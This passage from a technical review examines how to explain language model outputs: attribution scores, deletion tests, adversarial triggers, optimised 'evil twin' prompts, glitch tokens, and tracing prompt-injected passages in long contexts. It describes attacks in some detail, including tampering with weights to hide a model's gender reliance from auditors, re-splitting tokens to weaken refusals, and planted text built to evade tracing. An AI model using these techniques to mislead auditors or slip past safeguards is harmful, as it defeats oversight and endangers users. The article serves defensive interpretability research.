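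Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, using a version fine-tuned for each classification task and a general version trained to follow instructions. They first checked how odd the edited texts were, counting a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-following version, 93% to almost 100% of film-review sentences were off-distribution when important tokens were replaced by unknown-word or mask markers. When the tokens were simply erased, the rate was 20% to 81%, depending on which method had chosen them. With the three editors, it was 1% to 11%.

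In the fine-tuned version, hardly any texts exceeded the threshold, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged input. But the test flagged at most 0.5% of sentences full of mask markers as off-distribution, below the 1% expected for untouched sentences. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at estimating which texts are probable, as they suggest by citing work showing that it weakens this kind of detection. If so, the low rates don't show that the masked sentences were normal input for the classifier.

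The next table shows their results averaged over the three editors. Each number is the mean percentage of tokens masked before the label changed, with failures counted as 50%, so lower is better. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news items in four categories. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked texts.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, instruct | AG-News, instruct |
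|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Deletion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random choice | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

For the fine-tuned model, gradient size and deletion were clearly the best methods on film reviews, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP were no better than choosing tokens at random. For the instruction-following model, which is much closer to the chat models that people jailbreak, every advantage over random choice was small. On news items, no method beat random choice consistently across the three editors. Each average comes from only 200 texts, so differences of about a point may be noise.

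The theorem about complete and linear methods may not explain the poor results of Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, because either of two choices by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh could have weakened those results. They approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients with only five points, where Crothers and colleagues used thirty. They also computed the contrast differently for these two methods, scoring the target and the foil separately, rescaling both sets of scores and subtracting one from the other.

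The choice of replacement also affected which methods seemed best. For the instruction-following model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, but erasing and masking the tokens gave rankings that agreed poorly with the editors' rankings and with each other. This is fairly strong evidence against using deletion tests on chat models without checking the result another way. The fluent test is also flawed, because the editor is given the label it is supposed to produce. It can fill any gap with a strongly negative word, so the test partly measures where new words can overturn a prediction, which may not be where the old words supported it. The experiments also did not include refusals or any other free-form replies.

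### Misleading gradients and unstable maps

Gradients did well in that comparison, but a model's developer can make them almost worthless. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network that gives nearly equal scores to every possible answer but has very large gradients at chosen tokens, such as the first word or common words like "the". They then added its outputs to those of a normal BERT classifier. The combined model made the same predictions as the original 99% of the time on film reviews and 98% on a test of logical inference between sentences.

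But the gradients now came mostly from the facade. In the film-review classifier, the first word had the highest gradient-based score in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in a way that encouraged it to rely on gender when separating surgeons from physicians, and hid this reliance from gradient-based explanations.

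A function's slope can change greatly while its output barely changes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to f(x) = x never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it adds 10 · cos(10,000x) to the slope, which then swings between −9 and 11 instead of staying at 1. Integrated Gradients averages over these swings, so they largely cancel. It was the most resilient method, with the first word ranked highest in 2.2% of the film-review sentences before the merger and 2.8% after. But when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, its figure rose to 47.8%.

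To exploit this, someone has to alter the model's weights before others examine it. The most likely person to do so is a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor. An attacker who can only type prompts can't, and there is no reason to suspect such tampering in the open-weight models that jailbreak researchers normally use. An auditor who can run the model could also compare the gradients with the effects of editing the input, which should be much harder to fake without changing the predictions. But the experiment shows that accurate predictions constrain gradients very little, and a model trained without tampering might still happen to have large gradients for tokens that matter little.

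The other kind of tampering changes only the input. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) searches for word substitutions that change the attribution map, the pattern of scores across a text, without changing the predicted class. The search requires access to the classifier's predictions and the attribution scores, but not to the classifier's weights. It finds the words whose removal changes the map most, takes suggested replacements from a masked language model, and keeps those that change the map most. In one example, it replaced "press the delete key" with "hit the delete key". The classifier still labelled the text negative, with its confidence falling from 99% to 95%, but the correlation between the old and new maps was −0.05.

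This could matter if a defender used attribution maps to find the suspicious part of a prompt, because an attacker with access to the same scores could choose a wording that moves the highlights elsewhere. But Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack only on text classifiers, using gradient scores, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, so it is unclear how easily it would transfer to a chat model's refusals.

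They take the instability as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, assuming that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. That assumption is questionable because a model may reach the same answer in different ways for "press" and "hit", and a faithful map should then change. Some of the substitutions also change the meaning too much, as when a sports headline about "the week" becomes one about "the playoffs". And models that are vulnerable to adversarial suffixes are, by definition, sensitive to small changes in the input, so a map of such a model that did not change at all would be rather suspicious. A researcher who explains one jailbreak with one map would do well to rephrase the prompt a few times and check whether the same words still score highly.

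### Agreement and validity

A definition from 2026 separates two ways in which an explanation can fail. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution method faithful if it satisfies two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

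where Δ is the observed change in the output score for a token, Δ̂ is the change that the attribution scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model's training covered interventions of this kind, so that the altered input isn't foreign to the model. Gradients can fail the first condition, since removing a word is not a tiny change. Deletion and SHAP can fail the second.

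This definition is more precise than Jacovi and Goldberg's, and it fits their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. A method can be faithful to within 0.1 for masking single tokens but unfaithful for masking whole sentences. But the definition needs a rule for turning scores into predictions. If the intervention removes one token and the score is defined as the effect of that removal, the prediction is automatically correct. The definition is harder to satisfy when several tokens change at once. For example, if either "poison" or "kill" is enough to cause a refusal, each has a deletion score of 0, which wrongly suggests that removing both will change nothing.

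To secure validity, Madsen and colleagues propose training models on masked inputs from the start. They work at Guide Labs, which applied the idea to its model Steerling-8B. Training hides a random share of the tokens behind a mask marker, and the model learns to restore them. Because the model learns to treat the marker as a sign of missing information, researchers can later mask a token in a prompt and measure how the output changes. Steerling-8B also includes other constraints meant to make it interpretable. The company reports that it scores within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

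Training a model on masked inputs would make them much less odd to it, but a masked word still wouldn't be equivalent to an absent one. A model trained to restore hidden words may well guess what belongs in "Which poison will [blank] this weed?" and refuse anyway. The score of "kill" then measures what the word adds beyond what the rest of the sentence implies. This is a legitimate quantity, but it could be close to zero for a word that would have caused the refusal in a less suggestive sentence. Most existing chat models also lack this training, because their developers trained them to predict the next token from intact text. Further training on masked inputs could make the interventions valid, but it might also change the behaviour the researcher wanted to explain.

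Adversarial suffixes make the validity condition even harder to meet, because an unreadable string is unlike the text the model was trained on even before any token is removed. Replacing part of the suffix with ordinary English helps little. If the model then refuses again, the cause could be either the loss of particular tokens or the return of readable text. Replacing the same part with other unreadable tokens would keep the input roughly as unusual as before, making it easier to test whether the loss of those particular tokens was the cause.

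## Experiments that remove, replace or re-split tokens

Researchers can also edit the text instead of using the scores. They delete tokens, swap them for others or split the same characters into different tokens, then check whether the output changes. The early experiments used small models that gave a label or a short answer rather than a free-form reply.

### Fragments that keep the answer

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to a model's prediction for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated the effect of deleting each word with gradient times input.

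In one experiment, researchers removed words from the inputs of three models. One model answers questions about a paragraph, one answers questions about a picture, and one judges whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, picture or premise whole. On average, only 2.3 words of each question and 1.5 words of each hypothesis remained, yet the models were almost as confident as before. For example, when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

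On the paragraph questions, crowd workers scored 80.6 out of 100 with the full question and 31.7 with only one of these fragments. When the premise implied the hypothesis, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. Feng and colleagues also asked workers to choose between each fragment and an equally long random selection of words from the same input. The workers preferred the fragment 42% to 62% of the time, so the fragments looked nearly random to them.

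Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since training never teaches these models to become less certain when an input stops making sense. In one example, the paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Deletion scores would at least reveal this problem, by giving "Broncos" a low score. But the scores also changed a lot during reduction. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed.

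To test their explanation, they trained the models further to be uncertain about fragments. The paragraph questions then shrank to 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, and human scores on the fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't help. This is decent evidence for the overconfidence explanation, although the shortened hypotheses grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

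The fragment left after reduction is enough to produce the answer, but the model may not have relied on it when it read the full question. Perhaps the model picks the most prominent answer in the paragraph whenever the question contains little information. If so, many other fragments would have worked as well as "did". The fragment also depends on the order of deletion. If either "poison" or "kill" is enough to make a model refuse a gardener's question, reduction will remove one and keep the other, which will then look like the only cause.

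### Triggers that work on any input

Two of the same researchers, Eric Wallace and Shi Feng, then worked with colleagues to study adding tokens instead of deleting them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes their automatic search for triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. A trigger that works on any input presumably exploits something general about the model or its training data.

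For the task of comparing a premise with a hypothesis, one added word was enough. It cut accuracy on examples of implication from about 90% to under 2% in all three models tested. To find out why, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label in the dataset, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This measure is zero when the word and the label are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. The trigger words ranked high for the label they produced. Wallace and colleagues then took the words most strongly associated with contradiction from the dataset, without any search, and added them to examples of implication. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Word counts alone were enough to identify harmful words, which strongly supports a token-level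 explanation.

The same explanation mostly failed for questions about a paragraph. There the trigger was a planted answer with a few tokens on either side, and the attack succeeded if the model chose the planted answer. Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers per question type from words that often surround real answers, and even the best did only slightly better than the planted answer alone. Cutting every question down to its question word ("who", "when" or "where") had a much larger effect. The triggers then succeeded every time, compared with less than half the time on full questions. The model seems to pick a phrase of the right type, and the rest of the question sometimes leads it to the real answer instead.

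They also shuffled the trigger tokens around the planted answer. This usually ruined the attack, but the best of the shuffled orders worked almost as well as the original. Moving the trigger for "why" questions from the start of the paragraph to the end raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%. Deleting any token lowered the success rate on the model they had attacked, but on a different model some deletions raised it, from 49.7% to 72.9% for "why" questions. They found these deletions by trying them on that second model, so some of the gain may come from picking the best result. Even so, a token may be necessary for the attack on one model but not on another.

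A six-token trigger led GPT-2, which writes free text, to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The trigger contained the name of a racial group, but the name alone led to such statements in only 2 of 100 samples. The trigger still worked when Wallace and colleagues substituted another group's name.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that do the same job as ordinary ones. They sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt p* and searched for a token sequence p that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

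d(p*‖p) = E[log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

averaged over replies to p*. It is zero only if the two prompts produce every reply with the same probability. For "Describe the star formation process", the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4, while a fluent reconstruction by GPT-4 had 16.3.

Some tokens in the optimised twins were clearly related to the original prompt, and others looked like junk. To test whether the model ignored the junk, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for unknown words and measured how much the replies changed. The replacements generally had more effect on the optimised prompts than on the natural ones. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, nearly every token of an optimised prompt had some effect. They published these results only as histograms, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

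Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that many optimised prompts contain unnecessary tokens. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, a model trained only to continue text, and repeated the main experiments on five other models. For each of 208 Wikipedia passages, they found a ten-token prompt that made the model write exactly the same continuation as the passage. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the optimised prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, and they estimated that roughly 20% of all tokens were removable. They suggest that the search leaves useless tokens behind because it has to fill a fixed number of positions.

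| | Melamed and colleagues | Rakotonirina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prompts | Instructions | Passages of about 39 tokens |
| Edit | Replace one token with an unknown-word marker | Delete tokens one after another |
| Positions edited | First six | All |
| Measure | Change in the probabilities of replies | Whether the most likely continuation stays the same |
| Optimised prompts | Nearly every token has some effect | About 20% of tokens removable |
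| Natural prompts | Replacements generally have less effect | 61% of tokens removable |

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative 0.40, and an edit changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence is about 0.005, so the edit counts as having an effect, but the model's top choice and the continuation stay the same. A token can therefore have a small effect on the first measure and none on the second. Both studies also find that natural prompts tolerate more damage.

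That comparison is somewhat unfair. The passages were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so more of their tokens could be removed. After pruning, they still had about 15 tokens, compared with seven or eight for the optimised prompts. Melamed and colleagues also edited only the first six positions, and the important words in a natural instruction may well come later.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also replaced each token that had survived pruning with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data. On average, 303 of these replacements (about 3%) left the continuation unchanged, and the median was only 15. At that rate, a test that uses a single fixed marker will nearly always show that the token matters, which is roughly what Melamed and colleagues found.

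Some tokens, which Rakotonirina and colleagues call fillers, could be replaced with any of hundreds of tokens with unrelated meanings without changing the output, though deleting them did change it. Key tokens had only a few such substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Some other replacements changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned a continuation about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. So even in an unreadable prompt, some tokens seem to contribute their ordinary meaning.

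The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually formed a natural word pair with the first token of the continuation, and these pairs were about as frequent in the training data as pairs in ordinary text. Most other pairs in the optimised prompts never occurred in the training data.

The four researchers then labelled tokens as important or unimportant by eye, after seeing both the prompt and the continuation. Tokens labelled important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes. For unimportant tokens, the paper's text gives a median of 15 and its results table gives 35, but either number supports the claim that the labels track the model's behaviour. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from random labelling. However, the annotators had designed the study and could look for words in the prompt that matched the output. Whether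 anyone could recognise important tokens from the prompt alone is a harder question.

Results on word order also look contradictory. Melamed and colleagues found that natural prompts were more sensitive to shuffling than their twins in nearly every Pythia pair, but in only a quarter of Mistral pairs. They report no significant difference for Vicuna, although in one of its two settings natural prompts were more sensitive in only 39% of pairs (95% interval 29% to 48%), which suggests that the twins were the more sensitive. Rakotonirina and colleagues measured how much the continuation after shuffling overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.03 for optimised prompts and 0.02 for natural ones, both too close to zero to show which kind of prompt is more sensitive to shuffling.

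Neither study tested jailbreaks or refusals, but their findings probably apply to adversarial suffixes too. Some tokens in a suffix may be left over from the search that produced it, so researchers should prune the suffix before trying to explain it. The number of leftover tokens will depend on the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten only 27% of the optimised prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of their six models trained to follow instructions.

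### Tokens that training neglected

Single-token explanations work best for under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together in a sample. If that sample differs from the model's training text, a string can get its own token but rarely appear in training. The model never learns what the token means, and a prompt containing it may produce nonsense.

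Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detect these tokens from the model's parameters. In many models, the embedding of a token that never appears in the input stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short embedding is a warning sign. Other models use the same embeddings for reading and for predicting tokens. For these, Land and Bartolo take tokens that they know to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference u, and compute for each token's embedding e_i

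1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

which is close to zero when e_i points in the same direction as u. They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% even though the prompt calls for it.

They could check the proposed cause in OLMo because its training data is public. The warning signs correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious. The failure rate was 18% for those 993 tokens and 0.03% for the rest.

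Models that share a tokenizer provide another check. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 67 for the largest GPT-2 model. One of the 200, SolidGoldMagikarp, wasn't on GPT-2's list. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's own training data, had only 10. These models also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if tokens fail because they rarely appear in training. Few other explanations in this field let researchers predict which token will fail before they test it.

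Confirmed glitch tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes any token that the model can't repeat, can't spell or can't count the characters of. In ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary met this definition. Even the tokens that failed the repetition task alone made up 7% to 10%, and it seems unlikely that so many were undertrained.

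Tang and colleagues repair faulty tokens by changing how the text is split, without changing the text or the model. For example, a model that reads "fortawesome" as one token describes a fort-building game instead of an icon library, but it answers correctly when the same letters are split into several tokens. Blocking the merges that create faulty tokens did more harm than good, because the tokenizer needs the same merges to build longer tokens that work properly. So they searched for the best split for each faulty token and applied it only where that token occurs. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. Always undoing the last merge fixed about 40% in the three models where they tried it.

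Tang and colleagues also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. Because the characters were the same both times, much of the unsafe behaviour must have depended on how the tokenizer split them.

The repair is good evidence that the fault lies in the token rather than the string, but weaker evidence that too little training caused it. Shorter tokens make spelling and counting easier in any case, so a new split could improve results even for a token that the model had seen millions of times. This doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because the repair also fixed 82% of the tokens that failed at repetition and lowered the model's loss on the 32 tokens after the repaired string by about 4%. Both results are consistent with a poorly learned embedding, but also with other defects.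 A useful next test would be whether the repair works better for rare tokens than for common ones, but that requires training counts, and none of the ten models has public training data.

Re-splitting can also do harm, because splitting the same text into unusual tokens can weaken refusal. The researchers who reported this attribute it to safety training covering far less data than pretraining, so a model may understand text split in a way it never learned to refuse.

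### What deletion can establish

Suppose a model refuses to answer a gardener's question, "Which poison will kill this weed?" It answers when the gardener deletes "kill", but still refuses when the gardener deletes "which", "will" or "this" instead. All four deletions damage the sentence, so damage alone is a poor explanation for the answer. The gardener can reasonably conclude that "kill" was necessary for the refusal in this prompt. If deleting "kill" had changed nothing, that would not have shown that the word played no part, since "poison" might have been enough to cause the refusal by itself.

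The successful deletion doesn't show why it worked, because it removes the word, its meaning and its place in the sentence all at once. Deleting more words from the same sentence would have the same problem. Wallace and colleagues counted words in the training data and found out why their single-word triggers worked, and Land and Bartolo relied on similar counts for glitch tokens. For most chat models, only the developer could make such a count.

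## Tracing a bad output to text planted in the context

When a model refuses a gardening question, researchers don't know in advance which word caused the refusal, so they can check an attribution score only by editing the prompt further. Prompt injection allows a more direct check because the experimenter knows where the planted text is. The experimenter inserts an instruction to give a specific wrong answer into a long document, asks the model a question about the document, and keeps the cases in which the reply contains that answer. A tracing method then ranks the passages by their contribution to the reply, and the experimenter checks whether it found the instruction.

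The aim is to find the text that caused the reply, which may not be the text that supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a sentence and makes a false claim. The sentence led to the claim but doesn't support it, so a method that looks for supporting evidence might find nothing.

Suppose a gardener asks an assistant how to get rid of bindweed, and the assistant retrieves four passages from the web. Passage 1 describes bindweed and passage 2 is about soil. Passage 3 contains a planted instruction to recommend Brand X. Passage 4 is an honest list of weedkillers that happens to include Brand X. The assistant replies "Use Brand X", and the log-odds of this reply are

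g = −6 + 8v₃ + 2v₄

where v₃ and v₄ are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent. With all four passages the reply has a probability of 0.98, and without passage 3 it has a probability of 0.02.

### Removing random subsets

ContextCite splits the context into parts, usually sentences, and draws random subsets in which each part has an even chance of staying. It runs the model on each subset and records the probability p of the original reply, without generating a new one. It converts p to log-odds, g, because a straight line fits log-odds better than a quantity confined between 0 and 1. Then it fits a linear model, ĝ = b + Σ w_i v_i, by choosing b and the weights w_i to minimise

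(1/2n) Σ (g − ĝ)² + λ Σ |w_i|

where the first sum runs over the n subsets. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

The penalty makes the method practical for long inputs. Leave-one-out deletion needs one run per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one test dataset averaged 166 sentences. But a statement in a reply usually depends on only a few sentences, so a model with mostly zero weights can fit well after far fewer runs. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

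The gardener's case has only sixteen subsets. Using all of them and the paper's value of λ = 0.01 gives scores of 0, 0, 7.96 and 1.96. The penalty lowers the true effects of 8 and 2 by 0.04 each.

### Narrowing the search

Long contexts are a realistic setting for these attacks. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long contexts, found that even simple attacks can often succeed when no defence is in place. Computing Shapley values for every passage in such a context is slow, since 200 passages and 20 random orders require about 4,000 runs on long inputs.

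Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce this cost by scoring groups of passages. Their method returns the K passages that contributed most, with K = 5 by default. It works as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Compute a score for each group, treating the group as a single item.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Halve the groups that remain and return to step 2, until every remaining group is a single passage.

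For 200 passages, this means scoring eight groups in the first round and at most ten in each of the next five rounds. With 20 orders, that is at most 1,160 runs, and the later runs are much shorter because most of the context is gone.

With K = 1, the gardener's passages form two groups. Adding passages 1 and 2 never changes the probability of "Use Brand X", so their group has a Shapley value of 0. The group of passages 3 and 4 has a value of 0.98. TracLLM keeps this second group and splits it, and the planted passage then scores 0.92 and the honest list 0.06.

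TracLLM makes two corrections so that its scores depend less on which passages appear together. First, it averages only the largest 20% of the changes a passage causes, because a passage may have a large effect only alongside certain others, and averaging over all orders would dilute that effect. Second, it scores each passage by the highest of its Shapley value, its deletion score and its effect alone. These scores no longer add up to the total change in the output, so they are useful for ranking passages but not for measuring each passage's share of that change.

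Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search keeps every responsible passage if there are at most K of them and either all of them are needed to produce the bad output or any one is enough. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a reply that either appears or doesn't, whereas the working system estimates those values from a sample of passage orders and uses the reply's probability.

### Reading attention

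Attention weights are much cheaper. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, feed the context and the bad reply back into a model and measure how much attention the reply's tokens give to each context token:

a_i = (1/(L · H · |Y|)) Σ w_ij

Here w_ij is the attention weight from reply token j to context token i in one attention head, and the sum runs over all L layers, the H heads in each layer and the |Y| tokens of the reply. Most of the attention within a passage tends to fall on a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging a_i over only the k tokens with the largest values, with k = 5, instead of over all its tokens.

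Suppose each of the gardener's passages has five tokens. The tokens in the planted passage have values of 0.20, 0.12, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and every token in the honest list has a value of 0.08. A plain average ranks the honest list first, at 0.08 against 0.07. Averaging only the top two values ranks the planted passage first, at 0.16 against 0.08.

Several planted passages can also split the attention between them. The weights in a head add up to 1, so if m tokens match what the head is looking for equally well, none can receive more than 1/m. To reduce this competition, AttnTrace draws B = 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the scores:

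α_t = (1/B) Σ e_b(t)

where e_b(t) is the score of passage t in subset b, or 0 if the passage is absent. If the context contains five planted passages, a subset contains two on average. The shorter inputs also cut memory use by 47% for a context of 30,000 tokens. One weakness of the formula is that it divides by all 30 subsets, including those without the passage. A passage appears in 12 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so chance alone can noticeably raise or lower its score.

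### How often the methods find the text

In ContextCite's own tests, each article contained one planted piece of text. According to the main text, the method ranked this text first more than 95% of the time for both handwritten and automatically optimised attacks. The appendix gives 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini, and 90 out of 91 for another optimised attack on Llama-3-8B. The main text's figure matches only the pooled rate of about 95%, which depends mostly on the Llama-3-8B results.

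One of the misses may not be an error. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted string. The model also refused when the string was absent, so the string probably wasn't the cause.

Wang, Zou and colleagues used longer documents from three datasets: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs) and QMSum (meeting transcripts to summarise). The documents averaged 18,409, 11,214 and 10,614 words, respectively. GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong answer for each of 100 documents per dataset, and the researchers inserted text at five random places in each document instructing the model to give that answer. They split the text into 100-word passages, and each method picked five passages as the likely causes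 of a reply by Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Geng and colleagues later used the same design for AttnTrace. Each cell below gives precision (the share of picked passages that contained planted text), recall (the share of planted passages that the method picked) and seconds per reply.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 / 192 | 0.21 / 0.18 / 464 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 182 |
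| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 / 4 | 0.95 / 0.83 / 5 | 0.98 / 0.77 / 4 |
| Plain average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 / 2 | 0.72 / 0.64 / 3 | 0.81 / 0.64 / 2 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 / 0.55 / 456 | 0.71 / 0.63 / 1,043 | 0.79 / 0.62 / 418 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 / 0.60 / 411 | 0.78 / 0.69 / 648 | 0.90 / 0.70 / 362 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 / 404 | 0.96 / 0.84 / 645 | 0.98 / 0.77 / 359 |
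| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 / 22 | 0.96 / 0.85 / 44 | 0.99 / 0.78 / 19 |

The recall figures understate performance because about six passages counted as planted and only five could be guessed. An instruction that crosses the boundary between two passages marks both as planted. TracLLM's advantage over Shapley values is mainly speed. With 20 orders instead of 5, Shapley values reached a precision of 0.95 on MuSiQue but took 1,876 seconds.

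AttnTrace's lead was larger when the planted passages contained false information instead of instructions. With five such passages among the 50 retrieved, its precision on three question-answering datasets was 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for TracLLM and 0.74 to 0.83 for ContextCite.

Removing the text that a tracing method flags tests whether that text contributed to the bad output. When each document contained three planted instructions, removing the five texts TracLLM flagged cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA.

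A method can do well on this benchmark without tracking what the model computed, because the planted instruction and the reply both contain the wrong answer word for word. When Wang, Zou and colleagues ranked the MuSiQue passages only by their similarity in meaning to the reply, precision was 0.72 and recall 0.61, almost identical to ContextCite's results. AttnTrace also works on replies from closed models by using the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B. In tests with three planted instructions, its recall for replies by GPT-5 was 0.92, but those weights can't describe GPT-5's own computation. The tests therefore show that these methods are good at finding planted text, but not that their scores are faithful to the model's computation.

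### When several passages are enough

Leave-one-out does badly because any one of the five copies can produce the reply, just as "poison" or "kill" alone could cause a refusal. ContextCite has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the log-odds of the reply are 2 with at least one copy and −6 with none. A copy then matters only in subsets that contain no other copy, so with m copies and no penalty, each gets a weight of 8/2^(m−1). That is 8 for a single copy, 4 for two and only 0.5 for five. With five copies, only one random subset in 32 contains none of them, or about 16 of the 500 runs in the table. The repetition could explain why ContextCite did so much better in its own tests, but those contexts were also shorter. A benchmark in *MINE* (2026) could help separate the effects of repetition and length, because it pairs 694 short contexts with versions of about 4,000 words that keep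 the same question and answer.

Scoring each passage alone avoids the problem of duplicates, and in the table it matches TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. But it fails when two passages work only together. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this by planting a phrase in one passage and an instruction to output that phrase in another. On replies by GPT-4o-mini, scoring passages alone had a recall of 0.14, and TracLLM had 0.95. AttnTrace reached 0.98 in a similar test. Word matching is a less likely explanation for these results than for those in the table, because the passage with the instruction didn't contain the answer.

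An attacker might also plant more copies than the method reports. For documents with ten copies, Wang, Zou and colleagues repeatedly removed the five suspected texts and reran TracLLM until the reply changed. This took 2.1 rounds on average and cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

### Planted text written to evade tracing

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested AttnTrace against an attacker who had full access to the model and wrote the planted text to evade detection. On 50 questions, the text still produced the attacker's answer 94% to 98% of the time, and AttnTrace ranked it first in every successful attack. But AttnTrace had only about eleven passages to rank in each context, and one failed attempt at evasion is weak evidence that a better one would fail.

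In another test, the attack depended on four planted passages together. AttnTrace's recall across the three datasets was 0.77 to 0.87 with five suspect passages and 0.88 to 0.98 with ten. A method that scores passages independently had a recall of 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers had to leave the user's instruction out of this test because current models mostly resisted the attack when it was present.

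The argument that TracLLM resists evasion relies on a proof, and the method was not tested against an attack designed specifically to defeat it. Asking a model which passages it relied on is much less safe. When the planted text was also written to manipulate these citations, GPT-4o's recall on MuSiQue fell from 0.60 to 0.36.

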